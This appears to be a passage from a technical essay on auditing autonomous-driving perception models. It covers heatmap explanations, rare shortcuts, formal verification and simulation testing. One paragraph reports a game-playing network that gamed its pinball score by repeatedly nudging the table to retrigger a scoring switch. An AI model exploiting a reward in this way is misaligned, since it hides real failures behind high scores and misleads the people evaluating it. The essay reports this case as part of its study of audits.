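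The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LRP, whose scores add up to the output itself and not to a difference from a reference. It also leaves several things possible. Gradients correctly describe the effect of a small enough change, and most methods work on linear models. Above all, someone can change the feature repeatedly and look at the output. If the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the feature, $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability of at least

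$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% effect on the output, five trials are enough for 92%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten pixels that can all vary at once require about 20,000 trials for 90%, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features.

A heatmap proves little by itself, but it can be useful because it can help an auditor name a feature to test, such as "crossing stripes". She can then switch the whole feature on and off in one edit instead of searching through combinations of thousands of pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also supports working with groups of features. It proves that scoring features one at a time fails even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups.

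### The chance of missing a rare shortcut

To claim that the detector uses no other shortcut, the auditor needs a search that would have found one. Suppose that a second shortcut shows in 0.1% of images, and that it takes eight examples to form a visible cluster. In a sample of $n$ images, the expected number of examples is $\lambda = 0.001n$. If every image independently has the same small chance of showing the shortcut, the number of examples approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least eight is

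$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{7} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

| Images in the audit | Expected examples | Chance of at least eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001% (one audit in 100,000) |
| 5,000 | 5 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 78% |
| 16,000 | 16 | 99% |

The threshold of eight suits a sample of 1,000 heatmaps, where SpRAy links each heatmap to about seven others. With 10,000 heatmaps, it links each to about nine, so a separate group needs ten members, and the chance of reaching the threshold falls from 78% to 54%.

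Driving images are also not independent, because they come in clips. Suppose the 10,000 images are 500 clips of 20 frames each, and the shortcut appears in every frame of 0.1% of clips. The chance that the sample includes at least one such clip is only 39%. For 1,000 images in 50 clips, the chance is 5%, far better than the one in 100,000 for independent images, because a single clip supplies enough frames for a cluster. But the auditor may dismiss that cluster as frames that look alike because they come from the same drive. All these figures are only the chances that the sample contains the examples, and people often misread clusters.

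Networks can learn shortcuts much rarer than this. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a few training images of one class in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often it clearly raised the model's score for that class. When the pattern was strong random noise, three training examples significantly increased this count in all six combinations of dataset and class that they report. An auditor who computed a heatmap for every training image would have only three examples of this shortcut, too few to form a cluster.

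### Can people find a shortcut they don't know about?

Most demonstrations of heatmaps involve a shortcut that somebody already suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which nobody suspects the shortcut. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

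To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the mark to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called it a shortcut model if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class, and a normal model if fewer than 10% did for every mark and class. They then compared heatmaps using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate similarity and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. These are the results for hand X-rays with the tag:

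| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and an ideal heatmap of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the same ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag when the model uses it (top row), but they also highlight it, only somewhat less, when the model ignores it (middle row). For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal heatmap more closely on the normal model (0.76) than on the shortcut model (0.71). An auditor who trusted such heatmaps would wrongly conclude that a sound model relies on the tag.

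Adebayo and colleagues read the bottom row as evidence that untagged images do not reveal the shortcut. But for three of the four methods, the similarity is weak by their own scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. This difference is of little practical use, because an auditor rarely has a normal model for comparison and wouldn't know which differences matter. Background blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. This is a concern for car cameras, because haze, a dirty lens or image compression can affect the whole picture.

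They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group there might be shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, and some saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images. Others saw the training images that most influenced a decision, or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

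| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Nobody clearly rejected the shortcut model without a warning, whatever explanation they saw. Among people who were warned, only those who saw TCAV explanations did. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the shortcut model's median rating by a point without lowering the normal model's, so they gave people some reason for doubt.

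These experiments did not test clustering or LRP. The comparison on untagged images also represents the case where an auditor has no images containing the shortcut. But a fifth of the horse photographs had the source tag, so SpRAy had plenty of examples to group. The results are therefore most worrying for shortcuts that are missing or very rare in the audited images, and for ones like blur that people can't easily see in a heatmap.

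### Replies to the experiments

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They planted three marks in simple pictures of shapes and, for each mark, trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't. They trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model used the mark, and tested it on explanations from models it had not seen.

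| Planted mark | Flat shapes | 3D shapes | Flat shapes, unaffected class without the mark | 3D shapes, unaffected class without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 99.6% | 69% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 98.7% | 61% | 98.4% |

The figures are the classifier's accuracy on heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, where guessing would give 50%. On the 3D shapes, the classifier recognised shortcut models almost perfectly, even from heatmaps of images that had no mark and belonged to a class the mark had never affected. These heatmaps showed nothing a person would recognise as a sign of the shortcut.

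They also criticised the similarity measure. In a test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal heatmap, almost as high as a perfect explanation, so the measure cannot distinguish a good method from a useless one on such images.

The reply gives audits only limited support, because the researchers needed dozens of models that had learned the same mark to train the classifier for that mark. An auditor facing an unknown shortcut doesn't have such models. The experiment shows that the information exists, but not that anyone can extract it without knowing what to look for.

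More recent work has tested whole procedures for finding shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes an automated search for sounds that recur in a model's explanations. The researchers planted five shortcuts, of which the models learned four. The search clearly identified three of these, described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but three clear successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

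Planted shortcuts are also easier to find when they are common. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of one class's training images. As the share grew, more of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside the patch.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that SpRAy's clustering doesn't include a statistical test for the whole dataset, and proposes one. The method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to each of three models, and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings. These tests reshuffle the data to see how often chance would produce an equally strong pattern. They can show that a pattern is real, but a negative result doesn't show that the model has no shortcuts.

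### Unseen inputs

Explanations describe a model's decisions only on the images the auditor examined. A detector whose heatmaps always highlight pedestrians' legs is using a sensible feature, but it may still miss someone in a wheelchair. If the audited images include no wheelchair users, the heatmaps will not show this problem.

Yang and colleagues showed that a model can score well on familiar images while relying on a shortcut that causes errors later. Their CIFAR-10 models all scored between 87.6% and 89.3% on ordinary test images, however many training images had the pattern. When they added the pattern to test images from other classes, accuracy began to fall further once the training set included somewhere between about 10 and 100 images with it.

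Natural backgrounds had similar effects. In one set of experiments, researchers removed a background, such as autumn scenery, from the training data, then put back a few images that showed it with only one kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such images were enough to make the model significantly more likely to report that object in other pictures with the same background. A driving model could learn a similar link from a handful of images, and the link would matter only when the background became common, for example when the service expanded to another city.

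### Failure rates and the whole vehicle

Estimating a failure rate requires counting failures in a sample that represents conditions on the road. An auditor usually picks images because they belong to an interesting cluster, so the share of failures among them is a poor estimate of the overall rate. Even a model with no shortcuts can fail often because of glare, distance or poor resolution.

An audit can show that a claimed miss rate is too low. In the invented test on 200 pedestrians, the detector missed 38 people (19%) after the auditor removed the stripes. If six in ten pedestrians on a suburban road cross away from any marking, and the detector misses 19% of those, it misses at least 0.6 × 19%, or about 11%, of all pedestrians there. A claim that it misses fewer than 5% would then be false, provided that the edited photographs resemble real people away from crossings. If the developer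 repaired the detector and it did better in the same test, that would remove this objection but would not show that it misses fewer than 5%. To show that, the developer needs a representative count and a bound like the one for road tests. The requirement must also specify whether it applies to single images or whole encounters, since a car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many frames.

A vehicle's safety depends on much more than its detector. In Tempe, Uber's car delayed braking for a second after detecting the emergency. In Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove on because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Perfect explanations of the perception model would not have revealed either fault.

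### How many queries does an auditor need?

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how far explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to a chosen feature. In each query, the auditor sends the model one input and receives a decision and an explanation. The model's owner keeps the model secret.

Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the decision changes for a share $\varepsilon$ of all pairs, she needs to test about $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ pairs to find at least one such change with probability $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this is about 3,000 pairs.

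One query can be enough to tell whether a linear classifier is sensitive to a chosen feature, if the owner returns the nearest counterfactual as the explanation. The classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, so the shortest way to change its decision is to move each feature in proportion to its weight. If the auditor sees that the chosen feature changed in the counterfactual, its weight is not zero and the model is sensitive to it.

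Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor is a region around the input where the model nearly always gives the same decision. In the worst case, anchors don't reduce the number of queries, because the owner can truthfully return regions that contain no new information. In experiments, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries on one dataset. For decision trees, the explanation was the chain of yes-or-no questions that led to the answer.

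| Dataset (depth of tree) | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (15) | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover (15) | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default (15) | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These results suggest that explanations make an auditor's search more efficient, but they don't apply directly to driving. A planner is neither a linear classifier nor a small decision tree, and even finding the nearest counterfactual is hard for a deep network. The auditor also has to name the feature in advance, so the results don't help find shortcuts nobody suspects.

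### Explanations that the company supplies

Yadav and colleagues assume that the model's owner answers truthfully. But a company that wants to pass an audit has a reason to lie, and it controls both the model and the program that explains it. Since the company can alter the explanations without changing the model's decisions, a reassuring heatmap from it is weak evidence.

Checking such explanations from outside can take an impractical amount of data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied an auditor who receives only a random sample of inputs with the model's decisions and explanations. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within a region around the input. To check the rule, the auditor needs other inputs from the same region. If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of all inputs, the number of inputs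 needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. For a region that contains one image in a million, the auditor would need a million images to expect one other from that region.

Regions can be far smaller than that. In their example, the inputs lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and another on the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or applies to at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of inputs. With 100 dimensions, that fraction is less than one in $10^{47}$, and a camera image has far more than 100 dimensions. They expect image heatmaps to be similarly narrow, since the rule implied by one photograph's heatmap would rarely work for another.

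Their result applies to auditors who can't choose their own inputs. An auditor with access to the model can fill the region herself with thousands of slightly altered copies of one image. But she must know that she is testing the right model. Yadav and colleagues note that she cannot detect it if the company answers every query from a different model. They suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. If only the explanations are false, checking anchors can take more queries than testing the feature directly, so the auditor may do better to ignore the explanations.

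A company could also alter its model after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) gives a number of random queries that is sufficient for an audit to withstand manipulation. This number grows as $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log|H|$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $H$ is the set of models the company might be using. Reducing the permitted error by a factor of ten therefore multiplies the number of queries by a hundred, and $H$ is enormous for large neural networks.

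The access an auditor needs depends on the work she has to do:

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations chosen by the company | Very little independent checking |
| Running her own images through the model | Interventions, occlusion and counts of failures |
| The model's weights | Her own LRP heatmaps and clusters from internal layers |
| The training data | A search for confounders that the test images don't contain |
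| The software installed in the cars | Confirmation that she audited the version on the road |

### Finding faults and certifying their absence

Defenders of explanations can point to faults that test scores concealed and that nobody was looking for. Besides the aeroplane padding, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a video game version of pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. Watching the games showed that the network moved the ball to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table so that the ball triggered the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong nudges. Because the network scored so well, there would have been little reason to check how it used the flippers without the heatmaps.

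Delzer and Bender cite a more serious case from medicine, in which a model appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers specific to each hospital. They conclude that explanation-based audits have repeatedly uncovered such faults in highly accurate models.

An auditor can find faults using explanations that are sometimes wrong. If a heatmap wrongly suggests that the model uses a tag, an intervention will show that it doesn't, and the auditor loses only the time spent on the test. But if the heatmaps fail to show a shortcut, the auditor has no reason to test for it, and nothing later in the audit corrects the mistake. The same method can therefore be good at finding faults but poor at certifying that there are none.

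Some of the criticism concerns only the effort needed to find faults. Heatmaps that highlight a tag the model does not use, as in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, lead to wasted tests. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that certain scores alone cannot support reliable conclusions, but auditors can still use those scores to choose what to test. By contrast, the rare-shortcut calculation and the limits that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved for outside auditors are mainly objections to certification, and examples of faults found with explanations do not answer them.

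There is also disagreement about how often people notice a shortcut they had no reason to expect. The aeroplane padding example shows that they can. The study with 200 participants suggests that this is uncommon when people look at explanations without clustering. Neither gives a success rate for trained inspectors who read clusters from a driving model.

A blind test with planted shortcuts would measure how often an audit finds them, which determines how much confidence a clean audit justifies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain kind of shortcut, and the audit finds that kind 78% of the time with no false alarms. A clean audit then lowers the chance to 0.11/0.61, or about 18%. If the audit uses only 1,000 images and the shortcut appears in 0.1% of them, the chance stays at almost exactly 50%.

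The company's inspectors would need to find 29 planted shortcuts in a row to show with 95% confidence that they find at least 90% of shortcuts, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. This success rate would apply only to shortcuts that resemble the planted ones in frequency and visibility, so inspectors who found 29 stickers and watermarks might still miss a slight haze.

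## Proofs and simulation for what explanations leave open

An audit of explanations leaves open how a model behaves on inputs that nobody examined, and how often it fails. Formal proofs can answer the first question for some inputs, and simulation can help with both. A formal proof about a neural network establishes that for every input in a defined set $X$, the output stays within a defined range $Y$:

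$$\text{for every } x \in X:\quad f_\theta(x) \in Y$$

The proof covers even inputs that nobody has run through the network. A program called a verifier derives it from the network's weights, but a person has to define $X$ and $Y$.

### Interval bounds by hand

Suppose a tiny network computes a steering command from the brightness of two pixels:

$$\text{steering} = 2\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) - x_1$$

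The function $\max(0, z)$, called a ReLU, is the most common nonlinear step in neural networks. The developer wants to prove that steering never exceeds 0.5 when $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.2. The simplest verifier tracks the lowest and highest possible values at each step.

| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
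| $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Doubled | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Minus $x_1$ | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The property is true, but the verifier can't prove it because the upper bound is 0.6. Since $x_1$ is always larger than $x_2$ here, the formula simplifies to $x_1 - 2x_2$, which ranges only from 0 to 0.4. The bound is too high because it uses $x_1 = 0.6$ in the first step and $x_1 = 0.4$ in the last, and a pixel can't have both values at once. Errors of this kind can only make the range too wide, so a successful proof is reliable, but a failed one doesn't mean that the network is unsafe.

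Splitting the input set tightens the bounds. The same steps give −0.1 to 0.4 for $x_1$ from 0.4 to 0.5, and 0 to 0.5 for $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.6. Together, these bounds prove that steering never exceeds 0.5. With 16 pieces, the bounds shrink to about −0.01 and 0.41, close to the true range.

This works well for one input, but halving the range of each of 10,000 pixel values would create $2^{10{,}000}$ pieces. Modern verifiers therefore also track how each value depends on the inputs. In the example, such a verifier would establish that the ReLU's input is never negative and find the exact range without splitting. If a ReLU's input $z$ can be positive or negative, the verifier encloses the ReLU between straight lines. For $z$ between −1 and 1, for instance, $\max(0, z)$ lies between 0 and $(z+1)/2$. If the resulting bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into separate cases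 for positive and negative $z$.

### Proofs for aircraft collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied these proofs to networks built for a real safety task. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 small networks in place of a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Engineers had tested an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

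Checking every combination of 300 ReLUs would mean $2^{300}$ cases. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, and it often had to split only about 10% of them. Katz and colleagues used it to prove that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in defined situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property took an average of 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks where the proof succeeded, and the program ran out of time on the other four. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case.

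Reluplex also found an input for which one network gave an advisory that its requirement ruled out. It found that 35 networks violated a different requirement, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the requirement wrong, an error that a proof can't correct.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since then. In the latest annual competition, three programs answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

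| Network | Parameters | What may vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Five sensor values | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

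A network's size does not reliably predict whether a proof will succeed. The verifier proved every property of VGG-16, the classifier from the heatmap experiments, which is by far the largest network in the table. It proved none for the traffic sign networks, although the two more accurate ones recognise more than 95% of German signs. It proved 66 of 72 properties of a simplified object detector, which works on images of only 52 × 52 pixels.

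The sets of inputs are often very small. The camera movements in the indoor test are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and was trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. It classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under any such change. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 levels classified only 57.2% correctly, and a verifier could prove that 35.5% would stay correct.

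Verifiers also contain bugs. The organisers marked at least one answer as incorrect for eight of the 13 programs, including one answer from the winner. On 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, the winner proved 34 properties, while two other programs found 17 counterexamples, so at least one question must have received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised nobody for this, probably because their rules allow small rounding differences in counterexamples. A claimed proof is harder to check than a counterexample, which an assessor can run through the network. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can confirm.

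### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

The collision-avoidance requirements were easy to write because the inputs were physical quantities. "An aircraft directly ahead, within a certain distance" translates into limits on a distance and an angle. A requirement that a detector find every pedestrian would need a set $X$ of all images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write that set as limits on pixel values. Pedestrians vary in posture, clothing, size and lighting, and a dark patch of pixels can be a coat or a shadow. A program that could reliably decide which images belong in $X$ would itself be the detector the developer is trying to verify.

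Most image proofs therefore start from one photograph and let each pixel change slightly. If the limit is 2 brightness levels, the proof doesn't cover a photograph in which the same pedestrian stands one pixel further left, because some pixels where a dark sleeve meets a bright wall would change by 100 levels or more. Raising the limit enough to include that photograph would also include countless images of noise in which no detector could find anyone.

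Such a proof could easily hold for the invented stripe detector and leave its shortcut in place. A verifier might prove that no change of up to 2 levels makes the detector miss a given pedestrian on a crossing, but the proof would not cover erasing the stripes, which is a much larger change.

Another option is to attach a second network that generates images from a few numbers. One set of networks in the competition generates camera images of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, then estimates the distance from the image. The winner proved 8 of 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. Such a proof covers meaningful changes, but only in images the generator can produce.

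### Proving steering between the test cases

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, defined their set using pairs of images from CARLA, an open driving simulator. For each of many camera positions along a road, they rendered one image in clear conditions and another in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{condition}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

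At each camera position, the verifier now handles only one unknown number, the strength $s$, instead of thousands of pixels. It splits the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and bounds the steering for each.

To decide how much steering error is acceptable, they used a simple model of a car. At speed $v$, with distance $L$ between the axles, a steering error of $\Delta\delta$ that lasts $T$ seconds moves the car sideways by

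$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

The simulated car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side and drove at 20 mph. With $T = 1.85$ seconds, a value fitted to the highway drives, the car could tolerate a steering error of about 0.84 degrees. The verifier had to prove that the average change in steering over the whole route stayed below this limit.

They trained two small networks for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. In each pair, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other from all four. The table compares the proofs with simulated drives.

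| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear | Kept lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, trained on all | Kept lane, proved | Kept lane, proved | Kept lane, proved |
| Arterial, trained on clear | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, trained on all | Kept lane, not proved | Kept lane, not proved | Kept lane, proved |

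No network left its lane in a condition for which it had a proof. In the two cases where a network kept its lane without a proof, the verifier checked a harder requirement than the drive did. It let the strength of the fog or darkness vary from one camera position to the next, while each drive used full strength throughout. Ghalan and colleagues found combinations of strengths that pushed the average error to about 1.2 times the limit, so no correct verifier could have proved these two cases.

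The calculation also pointed to possible failures between the test cases. For the arterial network trained on clear conditions, the average error was 0.37 times the limit in low sun at full strength, but 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.6. The network would have passed a check at full strength alone. Ghalan and colleagues believe the larger error at 0.6 explains why the network left its lane on every drive, but those drives were at full strength, where the calculated error was acceptable. The average may have hidden the problem, because an error to the left on one stretch cancels an error to the right on another, and either could take the car out of its lane. They have not yet run drives at the intermediate strengths.

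Such a proof covers only the change in steering that the condition causes, not errors the network already makes in clear weather, so it doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane. In low sun, the arterial network with a proof let the car drift 2.19 feet, which used up all the available room. The networks controlled only steering, at constant speed. Ghalan and colleagues left out rain because its random movement doesn't fit a blend of two images. Blending a daytime image with a night image may also not give a realistic picture of dusk.

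Within those limits, the method covers many cases with little computation. The arterial route had 133 camera positions, so testing every combination of ten strengths at each position would take $10^{133}$ drives. The method's calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Developers can often prove something about some parts of a car but only test others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that combines both kinds of evidence. The developer writes a contract for each part, which states what the part guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The program then calculates what follows for the whole system.

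Their main example is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the true distance is 20 metres and the radar and laser report 20.4 and 19.8, the median stays between those two values even if the camera reports 55. Vin and colleagues wrote such arguments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

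Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated scenes, so those scenes needed no testing of the sensors. The whole testing budget could go to the other 65%. If $q$ is the share of scenes covered by proof and $p$ is the lower limit from testing the rest, the combined limit is

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\,p$$

After eight hours of simulation with the combined method, Vin and colleagues could state with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes.

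A limit of 94.59% would still allow the system to fail about once in 18 cases, so the result demonstrates the method but is not evidence that a real car is safe. The simulated camera's output was the true distance plus random noise, so the example did not test a learned vision model. Vin and colleagues also assumed that the brakes work as specified at least 99% of the time and that the pieces of evidence are independent. They leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

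With contracts, a developer who retrains one model has to replace only the evidence that depends on it. Writing the proofs is also becoming less work. The braking proofs took significant time to write by hand, but Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the proofs for a similar drone example in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs, so a mistake by the AI would not produce a false one.

### Searching for crashes in simulation

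A simulator can repeat dangerous situations without hurting anyone. The simplest approach is to draw situations at random, but a good driving system rarely fails in them. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in front of it. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. The typical error along the road was 2 metres when the other vehicle was 50 metres ahead.

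They compared random errors with two search methods. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program chooses the errors. It loses points if the truck doesn't crash, and loses more the further the truck stays from the other vehicle. It also earns more for plausible errors than for extreme ones. Diffusion-based failure sampling starts with random errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model to produce similar ones, and repeats.

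| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | 26 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 5.5 hours |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | 3.9 hours |

The two search methods also needed 1,000 training runs each, which took about 9 and 13 hours.

The 94.6% measures how well the program had learned to cause crashes, not how often the truck would crash in practice. The program mostly repeated one pattern of errors that would be very unlikely in practice. The diffusion method found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and came from much more plausible errors. Of its nine collisions, four were physically unavoidable by the time the truck could react, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Only the random runs give a direct upper bound on the crash rate. None of the 2,000 runs ended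 in a collision, so the zero-failure bound used for road tests puts the rate below 0.15% for this situation and these errors.

Warner and colleagues assumed these errors as an upper limit on what an acceptable sensor would produce, instead of measuring a real sensor's errors. Their model also draws a new error at each moment, while a real detector might misplace a vehicle in the same direction for several seconds, which could be more dangerous.

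### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Finding a crash shows that it can happen, but safety requirements often limit how frequently it may happen. Random simulation can estimate this frequency if the developer can do enough runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a robot that failed 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. At that rate, it takes about 280,000 runs to see 100 failures.

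Importance sampling reduces this number. The developer simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } s_i]$$

Here $p(s_i)$ is how likely situation $s_i$ is on the road and $q(s_i)$ is how likely it is in the test. Suppose low sun occurs on one drive in 1,000, but a developer includes it in half of 1,000 simulated drives. Each low-sun failure then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the car fails in 50 of the 500 low-sun drives and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary random testing would have about a 10% chance of producing even one failure in 1,000 drives.

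The estimate is too low if the test leaves out a kind of dangerous situation. Developers therefore mix in ordinary random situations, but they can still miss a rare failure. They also need to know $p$, but there are no reliable figures for many combinations of weather, traffic and behaviour.

Another method, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into steps. If one run in ten brings the car within 5 metres of another vehicle, one in ten of those brings it within 2 metres, and one in ten of those ends in a crash, the crash rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use such methods, but that the methods work poorly when a situation has many variables.

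### Measuring the gap between simulator and road

A simulator can give false confidence if it is easier than the road, or waste engineers' time on false alarms if it causes failures that would not happen there. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and real driving. About three quarters of the studies tried to reduce the gap, but only 61 measured more than one kind of difference, such as both the camera images and the car's behaviour.

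Ghalan and colleagues first tried to create fog with a standard formula. The images closely matched the simulator's own fog, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to them than to the simulator's fog. A developer therefore has to compare how the driving system responds to the images, as well as how the images look to a person.

The most direct way to check how well simulation matches reality is to run the same system through the same situations in both. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) did this with a small-scale vehicle on indoor courses. It also tested setups that mixed simulated and real components, which helps locate the cause of a difference. For example, if a failure disappears when real cameras replace simulated ones, the simulated images are the likely cause.

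Overall agreement can make a simulator look better than it is. Suppose a developer runs 100 situations both in a simulator and on a test track.

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in the simulator** | 6 | 9 |
| **Passes in the simulator** | 2 | 83 |

The results agree in 89 of 100 situations, but the simulator misses two of the eight real failures. With so few failures, the true share it misses could be from about 3% to 65%. The developer needs more situations in which the real car fails, but these are hard and dangerous to collect.

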